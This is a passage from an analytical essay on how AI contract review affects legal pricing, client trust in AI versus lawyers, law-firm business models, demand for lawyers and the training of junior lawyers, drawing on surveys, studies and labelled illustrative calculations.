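When the advice wasn't labelled with its source, people were more willing to act on the model's advice than the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people found the same (7.08 against 6.82). When the advice was labelled, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The lawyers' score was 0.56 higher among people who knew the source, compared with 0.19 for the model, so people seem to place some value on knowing that advice came from a lawyer. But this only brought the lawyers level with the model, and the statistical evidence that labels helped the lawyers more than the model is weak.

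An answer's confidence is also a poor measure of its quality. In one problem, somebody's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model's answer used that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to, and pointed out that the question didn't make clear whether the father had been driving a car. A reader might easily find the model's answer more reassuring, because it raises no doubts.

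The three lawyers worked unpaid and kept their answers short, and one of them was among the researchers. A business owner who had paid for advice on a contract might react differently.

Lawyers themselves seem to care more about whether a document is labelled as AI-written. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), they rated legal documents with that label worse, and they criticised the language more than the correctness. In-house lawyers usually choose a large company's outside counsel, so their distrust could keep companies paying law firms even if managers would accept a model's work.

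Artificial Lawyer's *General Public Don't (Yet) Want Legal AI On Its Own* (2025) reports a survey of 4,152 members of the public in the United States and the UK. About 69% preferred a traditional lawyer and 27% preferred a lawyer who uses AI. On average, respondents wanted a 57% discount before they would choose AI over a lawyer. By that measure, on a $575 contract review, the lawyer's involvement would be worth about $328 to them.

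Models are already cheaper than lawyers by far more than 57%, so many people would now choose the model for a contract if they meant what they said. Their willingness also depends on the task, as nearly half of respondents would let AI review a rental agreement but only 17% would trust it with a divorce. The survey was run by Robin AI, a contract-review company whose customers used its software together with lawyers, and after seeing the results it recommended roughly that arrangement.

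Maya Tang, a student at Bowdoin College, designed a more direct test in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Decision-Making*. In the study, 356 people each read a summary of a legal case. Some learned that AI had helped to write it and that nobody had checked it, while others learned that a person had reviewed the AI's work. All of them then put a monetary value on legal services that use AI to different degrees. Comparing the two groups' valuations would show how much a human check adds, but Tang's project summary was written before the answers were analysed.

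### What a contract review costs

A company that wants software and no outside lawyer can use a consumer chatbot for about $20 a month. Sacra's *Lexroom turns database spend into AI* puts the specialist products Harvey and Legora at $250 to about $1,000 per user, apparently per month. A business that wants somebody to take responsibility for the review has to pay for a lawyer too, and the market already offers human checks at several prices.

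| Seller | What the client gets | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Paralex | Legal answers and contract reviews with a lawyer's verification | From $35 |
| Superlegal | AI review with a lawyer's approval, within 24 hours | From $117 |
| Crosby | Contract review by AI and lawyers | $400 |
| General Legal | Review and negotiation until signature | $500 for 4 to 50 pages |
| Terms.Law | A lawyer's redline, within two business days | $575 |
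| Conventional law firms | A lawyer's time | $500 to $2,000 an hour |

Superlegal (2026) announced its own price, and Terms.Law's *Attorney Contract Review & Redlining* is the lawyer's own price list. The figures for Paralex and Crosby come from less reliable sources, The Daily Workflow's *Paralex* (2026) and PointOne's *A Blueprint for the AI Law Firm*. The hourly range comes from General Legal's description of its competitors, so it may leave out the cheaper ones.

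General Legal, a US firm that opened in January 2026, charges a fixed fee of $500 that covers every round until signature, including calls with the other side (Artificial Lawyer, *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months*, 2026). An AI system reads each contract first and drafts the changes, and a lawyer then reviews them. JP Mohler, one of the founders, says a services agreement takes the firm's lawyers about 2.2 hours, compared with eight to ten at a conventional firm (Artificial Lawyer, *How Do AI-Native Law Firms Work?*, 2026).

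Eight to ten hours at $500 an hour would cost $4,000 to $5,000, about ten times what General Legal charges for the whole job. Terms.Law charges only $75 more than General Legal for a redline, plus $240 an hour for extra work such as several rounds of negotiation. An inexpensive independent lawyer is therefore also a useful comparison for a small business, which would never have hired a large firm. Compared with that lawyer, an AI-based firm's main advantages are speed and a predictable bill if the negotiation takes longer than expected.

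The fixed price may also be too low. Mohler reports a profit margin of 40% to 50% per contract and thinks each lawyer can handle 300 to 600 contracts a year. At $500 each, those contracts would bring in $150,000 to $300,000 per lawyer. At 300 contracts, the reported margin would leave at most $90,000 for the lawyer's pay and all other costs, which is too little for the experienced lawyers the firm hires. The margin is plausible only if each lawyer handles close to 600 contracts a year or clients pay for additional services.

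G2's *General Legal Reviews* lists the other prices as $250 for up to three pages, $10 a page beyond 50, and $2,000 to draft a contract. The review price depends on length, so the customer in the invented software contract would pay the same whether or not clauses 9 and 14 conflicted. The firm loses money on contracts with difficult questions and makes it back on easy ones. This pricing suits a client who can't tell in advance whether its contract is difficult.

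Covenant, which reviews investment documents, comes closest to charging separately for reading and judgement. Its software checks each document against about 150 questions, and lawyers look at the problems it flags. Clients pay a fixed fee for this analysis (Wooff, 2026, *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*). They can then use it on their own or hire Covenant's lawyers by the hour for the work that the software doesn't do. Roberts and Wilkins say its reviews cost roughly 90% less than traditional ones. Covenant hasn't published the share of clients who go on to pay for its lawyers, which would be strong evidence of what clients value.

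In-house review also costs money. Legal teams spend an average of 3.1 hours on a contract, according to LegalOn's *The 2026 State of AI for In-House Legal* (2026). If an in-house lawyer costs $150 an hour, each review costs $465, close to General Legal's price. A company whose lawyers are short of time might therefore send out its routine contracts and keep the difficult ones, where their knowledge of the business is more useful. But the surveys suggest that most companies plan to keep the routine contracts and send out the difficult ones.

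### "They told me it's OK"

Ryan Daniels runs Crosby, the AI-based law firm that helped to build RedlineBench. In July he told Semafor's Liz Hoffman (2026), in *AI is the business-model shock law firms need*, that clients really pay for someone who seems to know the subject and "told me it's OK". "Everything else collapses to the cost of a token," he said, meaning the tiny price of having a model process a word.

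Daniels has an obvious interest in this view. Crosby sells cheap reading with a lawyer's approval, so it does best if clients value the approval but place almost no value on the reading. If clients valued long hours of careful reading by junior lawyers, they would stay with conventional firms, and if they placed no value on a lawyer's approval, they could use a model by themselves.

He also has more relevant experience than most, since Crosby has handled almost 30,000 deals. He says in Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered* that in many of them a lawyer made a judgement no playbook would have predicted, sometimes during a call with the other side. Crosby has tried to teach its software to make such judgements but hasn't managed it.

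But in the same interview, Daniels says clients choose Crosby partly because it doesn't bill by the hour and returns contracts within two to four hours. He says businesses usually complain that their contracts take too long. Crosby's clients are therefore paying for speed and a predictable price as well as reassurance, and we can't tell from its sales how much each contributes.

Stephen Candelmo's experience suggests that some clients don't want the reassurance. After 29 years as a lawyer, he founded Paralex to offer small businesses legal help at a tenth of the usual price, and expected demand to follow. *Lessons learned from an AI-first law firm* (Runyon, 2026) reports that he found the low price wasn't enough. Many owners seemed not to want a lawyer at any price, and free chatbots made this worse. "People feel that maybe it's just good enough," he said. Candelmo may prefer this explanation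 to one that blames his product, but it is consistent with the surveys in which many owners signed contracts without any help.

General Legal has grown faster, from a little over 110 clients in March to about 400 in a later LawNext report. Many are investor-backed start-ups, and General Legal warns on its launch page that some contract terms are so harsh that investors won't count the contract towards the company's recurring revenue. A start-up's founder may need a lawyer's approval to satisfy investors, whereas an owner without investors has only their own doubts to settle. Some managers in large companies probably need that approval too, so they can tell the board that a lawyer checked the contract.

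"It's OK" could therefore be a prediction that nothing will go wrong, a record that somebody checked, or a promise from a person the client can hold responsible. A model can supply the prediction for almost nothing, so a client who pays $117 for a lawyer's approval is mostly paying for the record and the promise.

The drawback of paying for reassurance is that a lawyer who says "it's fine" may win more repeat business than one who gives an honest "50% to 70%" on clause 14. Daniels observes that lawyers disagree more as they become more senior, so a client who gets a confident approval from one senior lawyer might have got a warning from another.

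### What hourly bills concealed

Clients have rarely had to decide what a lawyer's judgement alone is worth, because law firms sold it together with the reading. Roberts and Wilkins cite a report that 90% of what businesses spend on law firms is still billed by the hour. A typical bill includes time from associates, the salaried lawyers who do most of the reading and drafting, and from a partner, who co-owns the firm and makes the important decisions. The International Bar Association explains in *The AI-native law firm* that partners profit from the difference between what clients pay for associates' time and what the firm pays the associates.

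This invented bill for the software contract shows how the money divides.

| Work | Hours | Hourly rate | Client pays | Firm pays its staff | Left for the partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate reads and marks up the contract | 7 | $400 | $2,800 | $1,050 | $1,750 |
| Partner decides what to ask for | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | 8 | | $3,800 | $1,050 | $2,750 |

The bill doesn't show which part of the work the client valued. Nearly three-quarters of it is for the associate's reading, but the client may have wanted only the partner's opinion and paid for the other seven hours to get it. A client who wanted only the reading would have received the same bill.

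If a model does the associate's work for less than a dollar and the partner still charges $1,000, the client saves $2,800 and the partners' earnings fall from $2,750 to $1,000. To earn as much as before, they would have to charge $2,750 for the same hour. The client's bill would still be $1,050 lower than it was, because the firm no longer needs the associate.

Eric Dodson Greenberg, general counsel of Cox Media Group, writes in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* (2026) that top partners already charge $4,000 an hour. He suggests that clients of the most prestigious firms may accept even higher rates if they are paying only for a partner's judgement. Their total spending on law firms could still fall. He also writes that firms have so far mostly used AI to protect their profits, which is hard to reconcile with the 69% of Everlaw's respondents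 who reported significant or moderate savings.

A client should therefore look at the total bill and not just the hourly rate. It should also get another quote, because a partner can keep charging $2,750 an hour only if no equally good partner offers the same advice for $1,500.

Clients expect outcome-based pricing to replace hourly billing for most legal work. In Everlaw's 2026 survey, 47% expected this within three years, and 81% within five. Billing practices can change much more slowly than clients expect. Pierson Ferdinand, a firm with partners and AI tools but no associates, still bills mostly by the hour. One of its founders told Wooff that most clients accept this because its rates are lower.

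### The price of a short answer

Once a model has found clauses 9 and 14, a lawyer may need only 15 minutes to advise the software customer to ask for an exception to the cap. At $500 an hour, that advice costs $125, and it could be worth up to $8,200, as calculated earlier, to a customer that stores medical records.

A lawyer who charges $125 for a short answer may lose money on it. If one such answer in 5,000 led to a successful $800,000 negligence claim, the average cost would be $160 per answer. A lawyer who charges only for time has to recover that cost from longer jobs. When models take over the longer jobs, lawyers will have to charge more for short answers, refuse to give them, or limit what the client can rely on.

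How much a lawyer can charge for advice depends on how many other people can give the same answer. Thousands of lawyers can explain why an exception to the cap is a good idea, so competition should keep the price of that advice close to the cost of providing it. Terms.Law charges $240 for a written consultation. A lawyer who knows that this supplier will accept a $600,000 cap has much less competition and could charge far more for that information, even though it takes only ten seconds to say.

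Clients may resist paying $2,000 for a ten-minute call, even if the advice is worth more than that. When people can't judge the quality of advice, visible effort gives them some reason to trust it. An eight-hour bill at least looks like evidence of care, while a short answer from a lawyer who relied on a model does not.

Fixed prices avoid the awkward bill because the client again doesn't see the hours. General Legal earns about $227 for each hour its lawyers spend on a $500 services agreement. In March, Mohler expected that within six to nine months the lawyers would need only a few minutes per round. If the whole contract took 15 minutes, the same fee would be $2,000 an hour. The client wouldn't see that rate, but a competitor would, and could offer the service for $300.

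A fixed fee can tempt a firm to do too little. Crosby charges once per deal, so it has a reason to get the contract signed in as few rounds as possible. Daniels presents this as good for clients, since they want to close quickly. They usually do, but the software customer might gain more from another week spent negotiating an exception to the cap. A firm that bills by the hour has a reason to spend that week even if the customer doesn't need it.

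Clients who pay a fixed fee can't see how long the lawyer spent, but they can ask which of the model's changes the lawyer rejected and why. As of March, General Legal's lawyers might alter between a quarter and half of the changes its system proposed. Some of those alterations were probably matters of taste. But if a firm's lawyers never alter anything, the client has reason to ask what their approval adds.

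## Does cheaper contract reading reduce the demand for lawyers?

If a model reads a contract that once took a law firm eight hours, and a lawyer approves the result in 15 minutes, the same work needs far fewer lawyers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a prediction the economist Luis Garicano discusses in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Law was one of the fields Amodei named. Yet the US legal industry had more jobs in October 2026 than ever before, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*.

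Cheaper contract reading can eliminate some legal work and create more. Models replace reading that clients used to pay lawyers to do, but businesses may also have more contracts reviewed, which would raise more questions for lawyers. The price of a lawyer's judgement could therefore rise or fall.

### More contracts and more questions

Suppose a company signs 1,000 contracts a year. Its lawyers used to read the 100 largest, at five hours each, and nobody read the rest. Now a model reads all 1,000 and passes the difficult ones to a lawyer, who spends two hours on each.

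| Contracts passed to a lawyer | Lawyers' hours per year | Change from the original 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | −60% |
| 250 | 500 | None |
| 400 | 800 | +60% |

This company needs more of its lawyers' time only if the model refers more than a quarter of the contracts to them. That could happen, but the 900 contracts nobody used to read are the smaller ones, and few of the questions in them will be worth two hours of a lawyer's time. The company will probably still accept most of those risks, but it will now know about them.

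Small businesses could bring lawyers more work, since many sign contracts without any help. Lawyers have tried to reach clients like these before. Harris Sliwoski's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us the 48-Page Contract* describes the legal clinic that Leonard Jacoby and Stephen Meyers opened in California in 1972 for people who earned too much for legal aid and too little for an ordinary law firm. The clinic relied on paralegals and standard methods, and charged $15 for a first consultation. But the founder of Paralex found that a low price wasn't enough to attract many small-business owners, so it would be unwise to count on all of this demand.

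Contracts may also become longer, as Harris Sliwoski's title suggests. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes an arms race in which both sides of a dispute do more legal work because it is cheaper, and neither gains. Digital files could have made it cheaper to search an opponent's documents before a trial, but litigators used the volume of files to drive up each other's costs. Something similar can happen in contract negotiations. If the supplier's model adds ten pages of exceptions to clause 14, the customer's model can read them for a few cents, but a lawyer may have to advise on which exceptions matter. Lawyers would gain work, and the two companies would pay more to divide the same sum.

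US federal courts provide the best evidence that cheaper legal work can lead to more of it. Zhang and colleagues examined the share of civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer. Among cases not brought by prisoners, that share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They used prisoners' cases, which showed no such rise, as a comparison, presumably because few prisoners can use a chatbot. Relative to prisoners' cases, the share rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends.

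Most of these people seem unlikely to have hired a lawyer anyway. Cases with a self-represented party rose by 86% over those three years. Other cases also rose, by 21%, but remained slightly below their 2019 level. In 2025, households' spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12% above its earlier trend.

These figures have little bearing on business contracts. Companies generally can't appear in federal court without a lawyer, and the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose only slightly in contract disputes, from an average of 4.2% to 6.7%. The other side also has to respond to a lawsuit, often by hiring a lawyer, whereas a business that reviews a contract with a model creates no work for anyone unless it asks for changes.

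### Does the remaining work become more valuable?

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation can raise or lower pay for the work that remains, depending on which tasks it takes over. They compare two US occupations that lost routine tasks to computers.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
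| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them with the harder problems. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, and those who were could earn more. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the difficult work of tracking stock and calculating prices, and left the counting and shelving. More people could do that, so employment grew and pay fell.

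In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They treated a task as requiring more expertise if its description used rarer and more specialised words, and compared each occupation's tasks in 1977 and 2018. Pay rose by 18% when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations vary. Occupations that came to need more expertise also tended to shrink.

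A task can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. For example, proofreading is a minor task for a professor but a skilled one for an editorial assistant. The same may be true of reading contracts.

| Who reads the contract | What the model takes over | What remains | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senior lawyer | The easier part: finding and explaining terms | Close calls and negotiation | Higher pay, fewer jobs |
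| A contract administrator without legal training | The harder part: knowing what the terms mean | Collecting facts and chasing signatures | Lower pay, more jobs |

The first row offers senior lawyers limited reassurance. The software that transformed clerical work followed rules that people had written out, while language models learn from examples and can do tasks for which nobody could write the rules. If models also take over interpretation, senior lawyers' pay could fall, as inventory clerks' pay did. US licensing rules would slow the fall by keeping unlicensed advisers out, but in England anyone can already sell advice on a software contract.

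The theory also assumes that demand is elastic, meaning that when the price of a service falls, the amount people buy rises more than proportionally. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that, in the case of accounting clerks, employers may instead have needed only a limited amount of accounting and used software to get it done with fewer people. A business with 50 contracts may likewise want only a limited amount of contract advice, however cheap it becomes.

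### Can a firm separate the reading from the judgement?

Garicano and his fellow economists Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026) that employers and clients buy jobs, which are bundles of tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate one task from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. If the tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak, and AI does one task by itself while the person's job shrinks to the other. If they are hard to separate, the bundle is strong, and AI helps with one task but the person still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

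Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work. Once customers could book online, they no longer needed an agent for that, and US travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved to more elaborate trips and charged planning fees, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. Accountants' tasks are harder to separate, because they still have to apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. A 2013 study put the probability of automating their occupation at 94%, yet the United States has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the government expects that number to grow 5% by 2034.

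Garicano's essay gives three reasons why tasks stay bundled in one job, and each applies to some extent to contract review. Clients often can't predict which tasks they will need. The software customer, for example, can't know whether its contract contains a close call until somebody has read it. Doing one task can also make a person better at another. A lawyer who has read the whole contract might notice that the low price was probably given in return for the cap. When several people contribute to one result, it is hard to know whom to blame for a mistake, so clients want somebody to be responsible for all of it.

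For routine contracts, these ties look weak. General Legal has already separated the reading from the approval, and Covenant's clients can buy its software's analysis without a lawyer's advice. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy*, a report on Garicano's ideas, uses a junior lawyer drafting a routine clause as an example of someone doing a clean, easily checked task that AI can increasingly do alone. A negotiation over a major deal is harder to divide, because the client's priorities change as the other side responds.

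The tasks that make up a lawyer's job may also become easier to separate. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano regards the unbundling of jobs, more than automation itself, as the real threat to workers. If a model could reliably identify close calls, even ones it couldn't resolve, a business could cheaply send a lawyer only those questions.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* presents another economic model, in which bundling tasks together can preserve the top job but eliminate the job of the less expert worker who used to do the automated task. In a law firm, an associate could lose the work of reading contracts while the partner keeps the client.

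### When does a company bring the work in-house?

A client can also respond to cheaper reading by doing more of the work itself. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for when this saves money. Let *F* be the fixed yearly cost of keeping the people and knowledge in-house, *p* the price of an outside review, and *c* the extra cost of reviewing one contract in-house. Each in-house review saves *p* − *c*, so the client should bring the work in-house once its yearly number of contracts reaches *F* / (*p* − *c*).

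These invented numbers show how AI can move the threshold in either direction.

| | Fixed cost (*F*) | Outside price (*p*) | In-house cost (*c*) | Contracts needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $120,000 | $800 | $300 | 240 |
| AI lowers only in-house costs | $60,000 | $800 | $100 | 86 |
| AI lowers the outside price too | $60,000 | $300 | $100 | 300 |

A company with 150 contracts a year would originally have paid an outside firm $120,000 to review them, because an in-house team would have cost $165,000. If AI lowers only in-house costs, the team becomes the cheaper option, at $75,000. But if the outside price then falls to $300 per contract, outside review costs $45,000, and the company should send everything out again. It would then pay $75,000 a year less than it originally did and have no more in-house lawyers than it started with.

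The result is sensitive to the outside price. At General Legal's price of $500, the threshold would be exactly 150 contracts, and this company could choose between the two options based on speed or convenience.

The formula applies to one category of work at a time, so a company could review its confidentiality agreements in-house and still hire a law firm for acquisitions. In-house lawyers may also use AI to take on more contracts without the company hiring anyone. Work could therefore leave law firms without any change in where lawyers are employed.

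In several surveys, legal departments said they were bringing work in-house, but employment data show no clear acceleration in that shift. Zhang and colleagues used US census data to count lawyers employed by private organisations other than law firms. These in-house lawyers made up 22.8% of all privately employed lawyers in 2010, 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT existed. The 2024 share is about three percentage points below a projection of the 2010s trend, but about two points above a projection of the flatter trend from 2016 to 2022.

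Industries that adopted AI faster didn't hire noticeably more in-house lawyers either. That test is weak because the data count a business as an adopter if it uses AI for anything. A retailer that uses it to write advertisements is included even if its lawyers have never tried it.

### How a firm can lose work and raise its prices

Cheaper alternatives normally push prices down, but Zhang and colleagues show why an expensive law firm might raise its prices instead. Suppose the firm charges every client the same price per contract, and each review costs it $1,000. Ten clients with major deals would pay up to $5,000 each, and twenty clients with ordinary contracts would pay up to $3,000 each. Then a cheaper firm starts using AI, and the clients with ordinary contracts will now pay the expensive firm at most $1,500.

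| Price | Profit before the cheaper firm improves | Profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $15,000 from 30 clients | $15,000 from 30 clients |
| $3,000 | $60,000 from 30 clients | $20,000 from 10 clients |
| $5,000 | $40,000 from 10 clients | $40,000 from 10 clients |

The firm's best price was $3,000, because a higher one would have driven away the ordinary clients. Once those clients have left, it has no reason to keep the price low, and it charges the remaining clients $5,000. In Zhang and colleagues' full model, the price can rise even if the firm keeps some of its price-sensitive clients, but only if the clients who leave are more sensitive to price than those who stay.

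The firm is worse off despite the higher price, because its profit has fallen from $60,000 to $40,000 and its revenue from $90,000 to $50,000. A client with a major deal is worse off too, because it pays $2,000 more for the same service.

A law firm's average hourly rate can rise when it loses routine work, even if it doesn't raise its prices. Suppose a firm bills 50 hours on major deals at $1,500 an hour and 50 hours on routine contracts at $600, for an average of $1,050. If it loses half the routine work, its average rises 14% to $1,200, although no client pays a higher rate.

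Clients' own rules on AI could strengthen the effect. In the model, a client allows its law firm to use AI if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, which grows with the value at stake. If the benefit were $2,000 and the client expected to lose a tenth of a cent per dollar at stake, it would allow AI on matters worth up to $2 million and forbid it above that. The most expensive firms, which handle many of the largest matters, would then gain less from adopting AI than their cheaper competitors. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an idea to test, and a small piece of evidence fits it. Among 41 large firms, those whose junior lawyers reported the most thorough use of AI earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million at those with the least.

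### Revenue, hours and rates

Recent figures for law firms look broadly like the model's predictions. Revenue at the 100 largest US firms grew by 13% in 2025, while billable hours in a sample of 50 of them grew by only 0.1%. Their rates rose by about 9%. These numbers don't fit together exactly because they cover different sets of firms, and the revenue figure includes fixed fees and offices abroad.

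Hours worked at midsize law firms grew by roughly 5% in the second half of 2025. The top firms' standard rates are more than $1,000 an hour, compared with about $600 at other firms. Thomson Reuters, which collects the data on hours, says corporate clients are moving routine and moderately complex work to less expensive firms.

But losing price-sensitive clients can't fully explain the pattern, because that alone would have reduced the largest firms' revenue. Their other clients must have bought more, accepted higher rates for other reasons, or both. Clients were also moving work to cheaper firms long before language models, so the pattern in 2025 may largely continue an old trend.

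Businesses as a group haven't cut their spending on law firms. Adjusted for legal price inflation, law firms' revenue from business customers was 0.1% below its pre-2020 trend in 2023, 2% above it in 2024 and 5.5% above it in 2025. The trend was slightly downward, so the increase in revenue was modest. Corporate work, which includes much of large firms' contract work, took up 3.5% more hours in 2025 than in 2022.

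Zhang and colleagues also checked whether hours fell in the areas of law where models perform best. Models do well on patent and tax work, and large firms bill fewer hours for both than in 2019, but most of the decline came before 2022. The comparison can't detect changes in smaller categories of work. If AI has halved the hours firms spend on supply contracts while acquisitions have boomed, "corporate" hours would still be up.

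The paper doesn't estimate AI's causal effect on legal work for businesses. Its employment data end in 2024, before the release of the models that now score best on contract work. The authors' ties to micro1 matter less here, because their findings on courts, employment and revenue don't depend on micro1's benchmarks. The figures are good evidence that demand for lawyers hadn't collapsed by 2025, but they don't show how high it would have been without AI.

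### Who is still hiring?

The US legal industry added 5,100 jobs in June 2026, its largest monthly increase in more than two years, according to Law360's *Legal Sector Jobs Spike With Work 'Churning Right Along'*. September was the sixth month of growth in a row, according to Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth*. Another 2,400 jobs in October brought the total to a record. These figures include secretaries and paralegals as well as lawyers, but leave out in-house lawyers because their employers belong to other industries.

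A fall in hiring would show up sooner in the number of new lawyers than in total employment. For example, a profession of 300,000 lawyers stays the same size if 10,000 people join and 10,000 leave each year. If employers cut the intake by a fifth, to 8,000, and departures stayed the same, the profession would still have 290,000 lawyers five years later, only about 3% fewer.

*USA:s juristmarknad fortsatt stark* (Karpmyr, 2026) reports that the latest US law graduates had the second-highest employment rate on record, according to NALP, an American association that tracks legal hiring. But large firms hired fewer new graduates for the second year in a row. They still took more of the class of 2025 than any other type of employer did (Law360, *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires*), while federal government hiring fell sharply.

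AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the large firms' cuts. These firms usually choose recruits about two years before graduation, so they would have picked many of the class of 2025 in 2023, when models were still poor at contract work. The effect of today's models on hiring will show only in later classes.

LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026) describes MinterEllison as the first major Australian law firm to admit that AI is reducing its graduate hiring. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports an analysis in which paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60% since 2023 while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Fewer vacancies don't necessarily mean fewer paralegals, since people may be staying in their jobs. But if paralegal employment is falling too, paralegals differ from the inventory clerks, whose numbers grew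 as their work became easier. In that case, models may have taken over so many paralegal tasks that firms need fewer paralegals.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has affected junior hiring in general. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, cites research in which companies that adopted AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people, while promoting more of their existing junior employees. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also sees some evidence that AI is weakening demand for young white-collar workers, and puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026.

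The timing suggests other causes as well. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, describe a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh on entry-level jobs exposed to AI. Conditions began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and nearly half of a 16% decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors think rising interest rates and cuts at large technology companies are more likely than AI to explain the early decline. Their argument is weaker for later declines, because models have since become much more capable.

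### Can lawyers learn judgement without the reading?

If fewer juniors read contracts, there may eventually be fewer senior lawyers who can advise on the difficult ones. In *From up or out to up and out* (2026), Roberts and Wilkins warn that AI could automate the work of the many associates at the base of the law firm pyramid and threaten the training of future partners. Such training is hard to replace with a manual because, as Autor and Thompson explain, people often master a skill through practice without being able to state the rules they follow. A lawyer who has read 500 software contracts may sense that a cap is unusually low without remembering where that impression came from.

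*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) turns this worry into an economic model. Each expert needs a fixed set of tasks done, uses machines for the ones they can do, and hires novices for the rest. The novices accept the job partly to learn from the expert. If machines take over four of ten tasks, each expert trains six novices instead of ten. The expert saves money now, but fewer people in the next generation have the expert's skill.

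No single firm has much reason to prevent this. In the invented bill for the software contract, the client paid $2,800 for an associate's seven hours of reading, which also paid for the associate's training. A client won't pay that if a model has already done the reading. The firm could still have the associate read the contract, but it would have to cover the $1,050 in pay itself. At 40 contracts a year, this would cost $42,000 per associate. If an associate left for another firm after three years, that firm would benefit from the $126,000 spent on training.

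Others doubt that the old system taught much. The full title of Logan Brown's *My first law firm billed clients $600 per hour* (2026) describes the work as using a Harvard degree for data entry. Brown has since founded an AI-powered law firm, Soxton, and so has a reason to criticise conventional firms. But the complaint is plausible, because copying renewal dates into a spreadsheet for a year teaches a lawyer little about whether a client should accept a liability cap.

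Experience also barely improved lawyers' accuracy in the studies of litigators' forecasts and hidden clauses, so reading another hundred contracts may make lawyers faster and more confident without improving their predictions. But those studies didn't test whether experience helps lawyers choose which points to negotiate or calm an anxious client, and everyone in them had read contracts as part of their training.

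Juniors could learn to read contracts through exercises. A firm could remove a clause from an old contract, ask a junior to predict it, and show the answer a minute later, which gives much quicker feedback than ordinary practice. It could also have juniors mark up a contract before they see the model's version, because someone who sees that version first may never notice what they would have missed. The junior would then discuss the differences with a senior lawyer. This takes some of the senior lawyer's time, but a junior might learn more from ten such discussions than from reading a hundred contracts alone.

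New kinds of legal work may provide training too. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) describes a career that lawyers are taking up as AI changes the industry. Legal engineers typically set up and adapt legal software, which can include turning a company's preferences into a playbook that a model can follow. To write a good rule on liability caps, they have to decide when the company should make an exception, which takes more judgement than data entry does. But a firm needs only a few people to write a playbook that a model applies to thousands of contracts. Autor and Thompson also warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have lost value.

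Clients wouldn't notice a training problem for years, because lawyers trained under the old system would still be working. A firm that stopped hiring juniors in 2026 would probably not run short of new partners until the mid-2030s. If models still can't handle difficult negotiations by then, the remaining experts could charge far more. A company that wants to avoid depending on them would have to start training its own lawyers well before the shortage.
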